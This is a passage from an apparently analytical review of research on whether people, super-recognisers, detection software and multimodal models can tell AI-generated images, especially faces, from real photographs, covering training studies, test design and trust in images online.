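Generators can also produce styles other than their default. Guo and colleagues wrote prompts meant to produce realistic images, but most of the GPT-5 faces still looked idealised. They did not retouch the images they examined, and the ones in the test presumably came straight from the generators too. Someone who wants to deceive people can ask for a badly lit phone picture, discard the failures and edit what is left.

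The kind of selection Kamali and colleagues measured would probably not lower accuracy from 78% to 54%. It lowered the hit rate by about seven points, which would reduce accuracy by only three or four. Removing the polish might have a larger effect. The AI-generated image that fooled the most players in Sightengine's quiz had film grain in its prompt, which is at least suggestive. Showing this effect would require testing the same generator with and without such prompts, and neither Das's percentages nor those of Guo and colleagues isolate that difference.

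Pavão also found an average of 54%, using portraits from Midjourney v7. This shouldn't count as confirmation of Das's figure, because Pavão kept only the most realistic portraits and the players were volunteers.

### Faces and other subjects

Subject matter might explain the conflict if newer generators' faces were easier to spot than their other scenes, but the available comparisons disagree on whether faces are easier. In the survey by Cooke and colleagues, people were right 46.6% of the time on faces and 54.4% on landscapes, according to Högemann and colleagues. Lu and colleagues found the reverse, with accuracy of about 65% on pictures of men and women, 56.5% on landscapes and 50.8% on objects.

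The difference probably comes from the generators. Cooke and colleagues included three versions of StyleGAN, whose faces are hard to spot, whereas Lu and colleagues used Midjourney v5 for pictures of people. If so, neither faces nor landscapes are easier to spot in general, and correcting a score for subject makes little sense without also knowing the generator. Switching from portraits to scenes could still lower the score for GPT-5, but these results can't show by how much.

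### Getting used to one generator

The tests also differ in how much viewers could learn while taking them. Each participant in Guo and colleagues' experiment saw fakes from only one generator, and half of the questions showed a pair of faces, one of which was always fake. Even without feedback, a person might notice that one face in each pair had the same flawless finish, then look for that finish in the single images. Learning this way would be harder with a mixture of generators, and it would help most with generators that have a consistent style. The experiment didn't test this inference either.

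The participants were also younger than the general population, with 38% under 25. This age group did better than older people, especially on GRAM-HD, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. A representative sample of adults would therefore probably do worse on average, particularly on the newer generators.

Several of these differences together may explain the 24-point gap. A fairly young group judging polished portraits from a single generator among casual snapshots should score higher than the public judging varied pictures. The choice of photographs probably matters most, because polished AI images stand out among casual snapshots but can blend in with equally polished photographs.

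### What a fair series over time would need

To test whether newer generators are harder to spot, researchers would have to change only the generator. The photographs are the most important thing to keep the same. They should include both snapshots and professional work, and should stay private so that later generators aren't trained on them. Each generator should receive the same prompts, and the test should always use the same format, viewing time, image size and proportion of fakes. Reports should give hit rates and false alarm rates separately.

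The series also needs a fixed rule for selecting images. One version could take the first image from every prompt, which would measure what a casual user gets. Another could take the best of a fixed number of attempts, perhaps with prompts tailored to each generator, to measure what a determined faker can achieve. The two results could well change differently over time. For example, a company might make its default style glossier because customers like it, even as its generator became better at imitating an ordinary snapshot on request.

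Viewers change too. People who have learned to associate a glossy look with AI may now spot images from 2022 that would have fooled them at the time. Each new round of testing should therefore include some of the old images and recruit people in the same way as before. If scores on the old images rise, the viewers have improved, and researchers can account for that when they judge the new generators.

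The series would also need many more images than most of these tests used. In the survey Lee describes, success rates on individual images had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With that much variation, measuring the difference between two generators to within five points would take about 70 images from each. Högemann and colleagues used five images per generator, Conjointly used six in its latest survey, and Guo and colleagues used about 15 in each test.

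## Training experiments and differences between people

People may fail to recognise an AI-generated image because it doesn't visibly differ from a photograph, or because they don't know which differences matter. Training experiments help separate these explanations. If a short lesson raises scores on new images, those images must contain usable information. A failed lesson is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, since a different lesson might have worked.

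Viewers had already scored below chance on White StyleGAN faces, which showed that they can see a difference between these faces and photographs but misread it. Miller and colleagues' program could tell the two apart using only ordinary people's ratings, and a training experiment published in June 2026 built on their work.

### Rating faces on six qualities

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people at the Australian National University on six qualities of faces. Generated faces tend to look more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

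Participants saw a face labelled as human or AI-generated, then rated it on one of the qualities. Nobody told them which qualities pointed to AI, so they had to work that out from the labels. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes six blocks of 96 tasks, 576 in all. The researchers' own account, *People can learn to spot AI faces* (Dawel, Mah and colleagues), describes around 100 faces and about an hour of training. All the generated faces came from StyleGAN3.

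The researchers tested participants before and after training, using faces that had not appeared in the training. In one test, participants saw two human faces and one generated face and had to pick the generated one. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%. Everyone improved, and people also answered faster. The "near-perfect detection" in the paper's abstract refers only to the best performers, several of whom came close to 100%.

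Guessing would give 33% on this test, so people started only slightly above chance. Assuming they picked whichever face looked most artificial to them, their d′ rose from about 0.2 to about 1.65. In an unbiased single-image test, the same improvement would raise accuracy from about 55% to 80%, which is a large gain but less than a doubling.

A separate control study, which tested people twice, ruled out practice at the test as the explanation. A laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online with new participants. MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour. One of the Canadian researchers says that people improved just as much as in Australia, although the figure sounds smaller. The two figures may come from different tests.

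It is less clear which part of the training worked. In ANU Reporter's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel said that untrained people often take symmetry, good proportions and attractiveness as signs that a face is human. In the earlier study by Miller and colleagues, people did misread proportions this way, but they already interpreted symmetry and attractiveness correctly. Participants in the training study also saw hundreds of labelled faces, and may have learned from the labels without needing the ratings. A comparison group that saw the same labelled faces but rated something irrelevant could test this. In the training paper, the researchers only "speculate" that attention to overall impressions made the difference.

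### Five minutes on artifacts

Gray and colleagues, whose untrained viewers did worse than chance on StyleGAN3 faces, tried a much shorter lesson about artifacts that took about five minutes. Participants looked at six generated faces, each with a note pointing out a flaw, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. They then judged ten faces, learning after each answer whether they were right, and looked at the flawed examples again.

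The experiment compared ordinary viewers with super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. To qualify, super-recognisers had to have scored at least two standard deviations above average on three tests of face memory or face matching, and at least one and a half above average on a fourth test if they had taken one.

| Viewers | Generated faces called AI | d′ | Bias (c) | Correct side by side |
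|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |
| Ordinary viewers, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% |
| Ordinary viewers, trained | 51% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |

(The first three columns of figures come from single-image tests. The paper prints the last d′ as −0.07, but its hit rate and test statistics fit +0.07. Neither value differs reliably from zero.)

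The trained and untrained groups were different people, so the table doesn't show anyone's scores before and after the lesson. The team recruited the trained groups later instead of assigning people at random. But the trained super-recognisers scored slightly lower than the untrained ones on some of the face tests, so greater natural ability is unlikely to explain why they did better.

After training, super-recognisers were clearly better than chance, while ordinary viewers had only stopped being worse than chance. Reversing all their untrained answers would have helped ordinary viewers more than the training did, raising their d′ from −0.49 to 0.49. People in the Australian training could at least find out that their impressions were misleading them, which the lesson on artifacts didn't cover.

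Gray and colleagues expected super-recognisers to gain less from the lesson if they were already good at noticing artifacts. But they gained at least as much as ordinary viewers, which suggests that their advantage comes from other cues. An earlier study by Dunn and colleagues supports this, finding that super-recognisers were less likely to rely on how familiar or memorable a face looked, two of the impressions that mislead ordinary viewers.

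Trained people also took longer to answer. Ordinary viewers averaged 3.0 seconds per face with training and 1.6 without, while super-recognisers averaged 4.3 with training and 2.2 without. Looking for flaws takes time, but participants trained on overall impressions became faster.

### More suspicion without more skill

The hit rates in the table make the five-minute lesson look more effective than it was. Both untrained groups leaned towards answering "real", and neither trained group did. Based on the average d′ and c, this change in bias accounts for about half of the rise in the hit rate in each group.

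The side-by-side results avoid this problem, and they show a gain in d′ only about half as large as in the single-image test. Trained ordinary viewers did at least ten points better than untrained ones on 47 of the 80 generated faces in the single-image test, but on only 30 in the side-by-side test. They did worse than untrained viewers on 28 faces in the side-by-side test.

In an experiment at the University of Groningen, training changed only participants' bias (Ederer, 2025, *Is it AI?*). Researchers randomly assigned 90 people to training and 103 to none. Trainees viewed 78 labelled pictures for five seconds each, alternating between photographs and AI-generated images. Research on painting had suggested that alternating examples helps people learn to tell artists' styles apart. Everyone then judged 42 new pictures, including landscapes, everyday scenes and artistic portraits. The AI-generated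 ones came from Midjourney 6.1 and Grok.

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on AI images | 46.7% | 58.5% |
| Correct on photographs | 67.5% | 55.8% |
| Correct overall | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Bias (c) | 0.27 | −0.03 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the group averages.)

Trainees in Ederer's study labeled more of both the AI images and the photographs as AI-generated, so their 12-point higher hit rate doesn't by itself show that they got better at telling the two apart. They may have learned from the alternating examples that about half of the pictures were AI-generated, and adjusted their answers to match.

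This bachelor's thesis has a warning on its opening page that a pass doesn't guarantee the quality of the research. The result is still fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points on the difference in overall accuracy, so a large benefit is very unlikely. But trainees only watched the lesson, without giving answers, rating anything or getting feedback, and the pictures were so varied that there may have been no single difference to learn. The result is therefore evidence only against this kind of lesson.

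In *Testing human ability to detect 'deepfake' images of human faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2023) compared three kinds of help with no help. One group saw labelled examples of generated faces, another read advice about artifacts at the start, and a third read the advice and got reminders during the test. According to Gray and colleagues, all three groups scored around 60% and the control group 51%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The gap of about nine points is nearly as large as the gain that followed Nightingale and Farid's lesson and feedback. These figures leave open whether the help worked, whereas the Groningen result comes much closer to showing no effect.

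Other lessons have also made people more suspicious without making them better judges. Ivory and colleagues cite the study by McGuire, Nightingale, Farid and others as an example, and the general training by Guo and colleagues seems to have had this effect on people who judged Stable Diffusion faces. Whether extra suspicion is useful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A bank that checks identity photographs might accept more false alarms to catch more fakes, but someone reading the news would wrongly dismiss more real photographs.

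### Whether the lessons transfer to other generators

Dawel and colleagues hope that overall impressions will remain useful for longer than lists of artifacts. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that a software update or a different prompt can remove a flaw such as a malformed ear. A tendency towards average faces may be harder to remove because it comes from the way generators learn.

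The argument is reasonable, but different generators don't necessarily depart from real faces in the same direction. Ivory and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much each face would stand out in a crowd. Adobe Firefly faces averaged 3.18 and real ones 3.05. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what Dawel and colleagues teach, so someone who had learned from StyleGAN3 that distinctive faces are usually human would be slightly misled by Firefly faces.

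Other qualities may transfer better to newer generators. Ivory and colleagues also asked participants how much they had relied on each of eight attributes, and only reliance on smooth skin was linked to higher accuracy. Most participants in the test by Sulimani and colleagues also relied on skin texture, and very few mentioned symmetry. Guo and colleagues found that newer generators often make faces look too perfect. Smoothness and attractiveness may therefore remain useful clues for a while. But people can ask a modern generator for an asymmetrical face with bad skin, whereas a plain StyleGAN3 model doesn't take text prompts.

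So far there is little direct evidence on whether this training method works for other generators. Dawel and colleagues say they don't yet know, and that the useful clues may change. They call StyleGAN3 one of the most realistic face generators available, but it dates from 2021. James Dunn, who worked on the study, says in The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans* that the next step is to test newer and different systems. The results of Guo and colleagues give some reason for caution, since people who judged GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion faces gained more from training specific to the generator than from a general course.

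Gray and colleagues' five-minute lesson used single images, but the trained groups also did better when they saw faces side by side. This is much easier than transferring the skill to a different image generator, because the faces still came from StyleGAN3.

How long the benefits last is also uncertain. Gray and colleagues didn't retest anyone, and Dawel and colleagues list durability as an open question. Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman (2024), in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, tested another training method, DISCERN-AI, in four experiments with 661 people in total. Gray and colleagues report that it had a large effect on detection of StyleGAN2 faces, which lasted at least 20 days. Guo and colleagues still found benefits after five months, though their groups were small.

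Teaching people where to look may not be enough. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of eye-movement research, found no viewing pattern that consistently distinguishes AI-generated content. In one experiment it covers, telling people to expect generated faces improved some of their judgments, but their eye movements depended more consistently on the instructions than on whether the face was real.

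### Why some viewers do better

Super-recognisers are better at this task on average, but not by enough to rely on. If scores in the single-image test by Gray and colleagues follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen untrained super-recogniser would have a higher d′ than a randomly chosen ordinary viewer about 73% of the time. In the earlier study by Dunn and colleagues, super-recognisers averaged 57%, according to PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*. Dunn describes this as about 7% better than motivated ordinary viewers.

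Super-recognisers' accuracy rose further when the researchers combined the answers of several of them, but combining ordinary viewers' answers did not help. Combining answers removes only the mistakes that people make independently, so if most viewers mistake the same generated face for a photograph, the majority answer will also be wrong.

Dunn also suggests, in UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors", people with a special talent for spotting generated faces. Some people score very well, but in any large group a few will do so by luck. High scorers would need to repeat their performance with new faces, preferably from a different generator, to show a lasting skill.

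Age may matter too. Nautilus' *What Goes on in Our Brains When We See an AI Face* (2026) describes a University of Florida study in which more than 150 people rated the realism of faces from 1 to 10 during a brain scan. Adults aged 60 to 89 rated generated faces 1.11 points more realistic than real ones, compared with 0.25 points for those aged 18 to 37. Natalie Ebner, one of the researchers, says that people are "worse than just guessing". The ratings suggest the generated faces were misleading, especially for older people, but they don't measure how often people would misjudge them.

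In the Groningen experiment, women were slightly more accurate than men. The correlation was 0.165, so sex accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores.

### Faces and voices

If some people had a general ability to detect synthetic media, those who are good at spotting generated faces should also be good at spotting generated voices. Ivory and colleagues tested the same 172 young adults on both. Besides the 40 faces, each person heard 20 recordings of real speakers and 20 clones of other speakers' voices, made with a tool from ElevenLabs. They could play each recording only once.

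Participants were right about 65.5% of the faces but only 54.0% of the voices. The average d′ was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices.

| Measured on both faces and voices | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| Response bias | 0.17 | 0.030 |
| Average confidence | 0.81 | Below 0.001 |

(The correlations are calculated from the published test statistics.)

Skill with faces explained only about 2% of the variation in skill with voices, and the link narrowly missed statistical significance. Ivory and colleagues found no evidence of a general ability, and they conclude that a link this weak would matter little in practice even if a larger study confirmed it. They advise police and courts not to assume that an expert on one medium is an expert on another. People also seem to need different cues for faces and voices. Those who said they listened for breathing were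 more accurate on voices, while skin smoothness was the useful cue for faces.

However, the test was too short to rule out a moderate link. If everyone had the same 54% chance of judging each voice correctly, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 7.9 percentage points. The actual figure was about 8.7, so luck may explain most of the differences between people's voice scores. Luck also affected the face scores, though less. With this much noise in both tests, a true correlation of about 0.45 between the two abilities would typically appear as only 0.15. A longer test or voices that people found easier to judge would give a clearer answer.

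### Confidence and accuracy

Confidence was the strongest link between the two tasks. People who were sure of their answers about faces were usually also sure about voices, but their skill at one task did little to predict their skill at the other. On average, they were slightly more confident about voices (3.79 out of 5) than faces (3.74), although they were right much less often about voices.

A person can be overconfident in general and still be more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. To measure this difference, Ivory and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same person, counting ties as half. Someone with no insight into her own accuracy would score 50%. The average was 59% for faces and 48% for voices. Average confidence in voices was still slightly higher for right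 answers (3.83) than for wrong ones (3.74), so the two measures differ in direction, but on both, confidence was almost unrelated to whether an answer about a voice was right.

Super-recognisers seem to have useful insight into their own accuracy, even on StyleGAN2 faces, which ordinary viewers often misjudged with confidence. Gray and colleagues report that, in the study by Dunn and colleagues, super-recognisers' confidence was related to their accuracy.

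Training may give ordinary people some of the same insight. Dawel and colleagues found that participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after training. Labels during the training had shown them hundreds of times which faces were generated. People who see a stranger's profile picture online rarely find out whether it was real, so they get little chance to learn when to trust their judgment.

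## Studies that test people and detection software on the same images

Several research teams have given the same images to people and to detection software. Developers can use the human score as a level to beat and test their software on the images that fooled people. The results also show whether people and software misjudge the same images. If they don't, a person and a program together could catch fakes that one of them would miss alone.

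These studies use two kinds of software. Specialised detectors learn from large collections of labelled photographs and AI-generated images, and usually output a probability that a new image is AI-generated. General-purpose multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can classify images as photographs or AI-generated without special training.

### An early comparison

In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested fifty people, who were right on 61.3% of images. The AI images came from Midjourney v5. The team also trained detectors on about a million photographs and a million images from three other generators. The best participant scored 73%, while the best detector scored 87% on a similar test of 50 photographs and 50 AI images.

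The choice of images probably widened this gap. Annotators had first removed AI images they could recognise at a glance, which makes a test harder for people but not necessarily for software.

The detector's score also depended heavily on where the images came from. It detected 99.9% of images from the version of Stable Diffusion used in its training. Its 87% score on the comparison test means it must have detected at least 74% of the Midjourney images there, but it detected only 35% of a larger set that Lu and colleagues collected from Midjourney's user community. They don't explain the difference.

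### Original files and degraded copies

People judge pictures on a screen, often at reduced size, while a detector may receive the original file. Moeßner and Adel (2024) show in *Human vs. AI* how much this difference can matter. They recruited 200 people, mostly through a university, and showed each person 20 photographs and 40 AI images. The photographs came from COCO, a standard research collection of everyday scenes, and the AI images came from two open generators, SDXL and Fooocus.

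People recognised 80% of the AI images and 90% of the photographs. A detector called Grag2021 recognised every photograph but only 56% of the AI images. All the images it missed came from SDXL. The researchers had shrunk all the SDXL images from 1,152 by 864 pixels to 640 by 480 so that every picture in the test was the same size. When they gave the detector the original files, it recognised 90% of the SDXL images, up from 12.5%, and 95% of all the AI images, compared with the 80% that people recognised in the shrunken set.

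Grag2021 also had an advantage because its developers had trained it on COCO photographs and on images from Latent Diffusion, the system both generators were developed from.

Degraded files don't always give people an advantage over software. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 20,000 images through messaging and social media services two to six times each. They also made copies by scanning or photographing prints, screens and projections. They tested 192 people and a range of detection software on the originals and both sets of copies.

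| | Original files | Shared online | Scanned or rephotographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 55% | 55% |
| DRCT (best detector overall) | 95% | 94% | 80% |
| SAFE (another detector) | 93% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 73% |

(Averages of the scores on photographs and AI images, calculated from the published rates.)

Sharing hardly affected DRCT but made SAFE label almost every image as real. People's scores fell by 14 points. However, Li and colleagues had fine-tuned both detectors on part of the same collection, which gave the detectors an advantage over the participants and GPT-4o.

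### Which parts of an image mattered

Moeßner and Adel also asked participants to mark on a grid of nine squares the areas that had influenced their decision. They compared the answers with a map of the detector's output for each part of the image. The correlation was only about 0.2 and not statistically significant. People tended to mark distinct objects. The detector's map often traced the edges of objects in photographs, but for 70% of the AI images it looked like fairly even noise.

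Moeßner and Adel conclude that people and AI models seem to pay attention to different details. This is plausible, but nine squares are a coarse measure, and a map of even noise can't closely match anything. For about half of the images, people said they had relied on a general impression instead of any particular area. People and models that use different parts of an image may also still make mistakes on the same images.

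### Images chosen because people failed

In *MIRROR*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point at which software becomes better than people at spotting AI-generated images. Their detector, also called MIRROR, learns common visual patterns from 200,000 photographs. It then tries to rebuild each new image from those patterns and treats whatever it can't rebuild as a sign of AI.

To compare it with people, the team created a benchmark called Human-AIGI, with more than 30,000 images from 27 generators. The 50 participants included lay people, computer vision experts and specialists in detecting AI images. They rated how real each image looked on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers recorded how long each answer took. The researchers put an AI image in a "human-imperceptible" subset if its realism rating reached a set threshold, or if the response time was more than one standard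 deviation above the average. The response-time rule can include images that people identified correctly but slowly.

Lay participants scored 76.9% and visual experts 88.3%. MIRROR scored 89.6% on all the images and 89.5% on the hard subset.

The paper calls MIRROR's figures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the scores on photographs and AI images. But some detectors in the same table score below 1% on individual generators. A detector that called every image real would still have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the figures must be hit rates, the share of AI images correctly identified. Without the participants' false alarm rate, a lead of 1.3 points over the experts doesn't show that MIRROR is better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

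MIRROR's hit rate doesn't seem to come from calling everything AI. Other results in the paper imply that it mislabelled only 1% or 2% of COCO photographs, although it had also learned its patterns from COCO. The same calculation for another detector, UnivFD, gives a false alarm rate of about 48%, which makes its 80% hit rate on Human-AIGI much less impressive.

The hard subset creates a different problem, because choosing images that people got wrong automatically lowers the human score. Suppose that 1,000 AI images are equally difficult and any viewer has a 77% chance of recognising each one. If each image is shown to one person, viewers will miss about 230. The human score on those 230 is zero, while a detector with the same 77% chance on every image still scores about 77% and appears better than people. A second group of viewers would also score about 77%. Human-AIGI had 50 participants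 and more than 30,000 images, so each image probably had few judges, and some may be in the hard subset only because one person made a mistake. Showing the subset to new participants would give a fair human score.

The subset is more useful for checking whether images that are hard for people are also hard for software. On five of the six generators that Liu and colleagues class as closed-source, MIRROR's hit rate was six to 11 points lower on the hard subset. For Google's Imagen 4, it fell from 63.5% to 52.5%. At least for these generators, people and software had some of the same difficulties. MIRROR's nearly identical averages suggest no such overlap, but they give every generator equal weight, including one that apparently contributed only seven hard images.

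### Synthetic legal evidence

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested people on the kind of picture someone might submit in a consumer dispute or insurance claim. They collected 200 photographs of things like dented cars, spoiled food, delivered parcels and receipts, avoiding any that looked professionally staged. GPT-4o wrote a prompt from each photograph, and six generators each made one image from every prompt. The researchers used all 1,200 generated images without picking the best.

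The participants were 136 adults, who were not required to have forensic training. Each saw ten photographs and ten AI images and could answer "unsure", which they did 5% of the time. When those answers are excluded, participants were right 64.8% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.76. Four multimodal models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 images.

| Source of the image | People answered "AI" | Models answered "AI" (average of four) |
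|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

People did poorly on Flux-2-Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image but better than guessing, with a d′ between 0.3 and 0.4 for both generators. Tan and colleagues describe people's results as indistinguishable from chance, but these are hit rates, which count only the AI images. People called the photographs AI much less often.

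The models also saw a different mix of images from people, with six AI images for every photograph. This mix meant that the models' bias against answering "AI" greatly lowered their raw accuracy. They scored between 41.9% and 63.8%, and people beat all four. If photographs and AI images count equally, the models score between 66% and 79%, and all four beat people.

This reluctance has less effect on a measure that uses the judge's confidence as well as the final answer. The measure is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen AI image as more artificial than a randomly chosen photograph. It was 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, 78% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.1, 69% for people and 61% for Qwen3-VL.

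The comparison may have favored the models. The photographs came from public datasets and web searches, so some may have been in the models' training data. Participants saw each picture at no more than 450 pixels high and couldn't zoom in.

Three specialised detectors did far worse, catching 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the AI images at their standard threshold. UnivFD caught none, although it had an 80% hit rate on Human-AIGI after Liu and colleagues retrained it. It is therefore hard to predict how well a named detector will perform without knowing how it was trained and what threshold it uses.

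### Whether people and software make the same mistakes

Tan and colleagues compared which images people and four models got right. The models' results correlated closely with one another (0.66 to 0.84) but only weakly with people's (0.26 to 0.34). All four models missed the same 39% of the AI images, so adding more models of this kind would help little.

The written explanations suggest one reason for the difference. All four models judged an AI-generated picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes to be real, and GPT-5.1's explanation cited its natural textures and lighting. One participant rejected the picture because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. Everyday knowledge didn't always help, though. People labeled 51% of the real receipts AI-generated, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thin paper.

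Tan and colleagues call the errors of people and models largely independent, which is probably too strong. Each AI image received only about 1.1 human judgments, so the "human" result often came from one person. If the share of people who would judge an image correctly averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across images, even a perfect measure of that share would have a correlation of only about 0.42 with one person's answers. Compared with that maximum, correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 are not especially low.

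*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) suggests that people and detection software share a cue that is supposed to be invisible. When AI alters part of a photograph, it also leaves a faint trace across the rest of the picture, which detectors rely on. In a test of 153 people, participants recognised 63.8% of the edited pictures with the trace and 56.2% of those without it. When the edit was away from the most eye-catching area, the difference was 15.5 percentage points for faces but close to zero for indoor scenes without people.

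Combining people and models could still help. In the legal evidence test, most people were right and most models wrong on 19% of the images, and the reverse was true for 10%. Majorities of both were wrong on another 15%. When people and models disagree, however, a reviewer has to decide which answer to trust. The models never called a photograph AI in this test, so a reviewer could reasonably have trusted them whenever they answered "AI". But if people had then checked every image the models accepted as a photograph, they would still have wrongly rejected 36% of the photographs.

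### Microsoft's figure of 95%

Roca and colleagues report that a detector under development at Microsoft is right more than 95% of the time on both photographs and AI images, compared with 62% for players of the company's quiz. They don't say whether the detector was tested on the quiz images, whether it was trained on images from the same generators, or whether the files were originals or compressed copies. A large lead over people is plausible, since DRCT also had one on original files. But the two percentages can show how much better the detector is only if they come from the same images in the same condition.

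Results on images from the internet can also be much lower. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them with false claims about events, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 detectors and multimodal models. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly identified 60% of the AI images and 98% of the photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 79%. One specialised detector averaged 95% on eight other collections but only 61% on this one. Yu and colleagues didn't test people, so their results don't show whether people would have done better than the software.

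## Experiments on trust and sharing when viewers are not told to look for fakes

Nearly all the participants described so far knew that some of the pictures were AI-generated and were asked to find them. People scrolling through social media may never wonder where a picture came from, and may care more about whether the story attached to it is true. They can't judge that from the picture's origin alone, because an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true report and a real photograph can have a misleading caption. Some researchers therefore measure belief, trust or willingness to share, often without asking participants where the picture came from.

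### From the test to the feed

Telling people that fakes are present makes them more suspicious, but doesn't necessarily make them better at finding fakes. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of deepfake videos in which warnings made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake ones. Without a warning, people will therefore probably notice fewer AI-generated images, but also wrongly suspect fewer photographs.

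Inattention also lowers detection. A cognitive psychologist writing for The Conversation points out that people process pictures quickly and uncritically while scrolling. Speed alone may matter less than this suggests, since players in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues did fairly well after one second of viewing, but they had nothing else to look at and knew to look for fakes. Small screens also make detection harder by hiding small flaws, although a suspicious viewer can usually enlarge a picture on her phone, which many tests don't allow.

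A caption could make an AI-generated image easier to detect by naming a place or date that the viewer can check, or harder to detect by explaining away something odd in the picture. Live Science's *AI images are more convincing than ever*, a commentary by a researcher, argues that people rely on their existing beliefs when they can no longer judge an image by its polish or source. They may then accept fabricated pictures that fit those beliefs and dismiss real ones that don't.

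Knowing a picture's source helps people who investigate that source, for example by looking at the account that posted the picture, but just seeing a respected name may make little difference. Cuihua (Cindy) Shen, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, led an online experiment in which 3,476 people rated the credibility of faked pictures. According to UC Davis, most gave them fairly low ratings, even when the researchers attributed the pictures to The New York Times or NPR. Participants' internet skills, photo-editing experience and social media use did predict their ratings. The experiment predates modern image generators, and participants judged credibility because the researchers asked them to.

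Other people's comments may help viewers more than anything they do themselves, because one person who spots a malformed hand can point it out to thousands. But a confident, mistaken comment can just as easily convince them that a real photograph is fake.

People also often see popular pictures repeatedly, whereas most tests show each one once. In an experiment at Tel Aviv University, participants saw a mixture of photographs and AI-generated images. Later they saw the same images among new ones, and judged whether each showed a real person, place or event. TPS-IL, an Israeli news agency, reports that people found the familiar images more credible, whether they were photographs or AI-generated. The effect was strongest among people who were usually sceptical of visual media, who may have had more room to become less sceptical.

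### When AI-generated images are rare

People may miss a larger proportion of AI-generated images in their feeds than in a test if those images are much rarer in their feeds. In simulated baggage screening, people miss a larger proportion of weapons when weapons are rare. No published experiment seems to have varied the share of AI-generated images in the same way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

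Signal detection theory shows how large it could be. Suppose a viewer has a d′ of 1.35, the published figure for players in Kamali and colleagues' experiment, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half the images are AI-generated, her best threshold is halfway between the two peaks, and she catches 75% of the AI images. If only 5% are AI-generated, nearly all the images she could misjudge are photographs, so she should require much stronger evidence before answering "AI". With her new best threshold, she catches only about 7% of the AI images and mistakes about 0.2% of the photographs for AI.

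Real viewers would probably not adjust this far. They don't know the share of AI images, and they may mind being fooled more than doubting a real photograph. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) examines what happens when detection software is used to find rare fakes, but it assumes the software's error rates are fixed, and people's may not be.

Researchers could easily test this by showing several groups the same AI images among different numbers of photographs, without revealing the proportions, and comparing the groups' hit rates and false alarm rates.

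### What scepticism costs

Shen argues in a UC Davis magazine article that "seeing is believing" used to save people mental effort. Now, she says, "we have to make skepticism our default". She calls this inefficient because it burdens individuals with a problem that platforms helped create. She compares low-quality AI content to pollution in a reservoir, where a few bad actors can spoil a shared resource.

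The article describes two new studies by Shen and her colleagues. In the first, they examined over 28,000 AI-generated pictures from Instagram. Even the most realistic had something unrealistic in their physical details, the behaviour they showed or their setting. A collection of known AI images may leave out the ones nobody noticed, so this doesn't mean that every AI image has such a flaw. In the second, they developed a media literacy scale with participants from Western and Asian countries. The scale includes people's ratings of their own skills, which are often inaccurate, as well as objective tests.

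Neither study measures whether scepticism makes people disbelieve real photographs. Shen's warning about its cost is therefore an argument and not an experimental finding.

The closest evidence comes from research on news in general. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Hoes and colleagues tested three ways of countering misinformation, which reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. A review of 67 papers by Pfänder and Altay found that people were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. If the same applies to pictures, people already reject authentic ones too often, and a general warning to be suspicious could do harm.

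### Pictures on web pages and profiles

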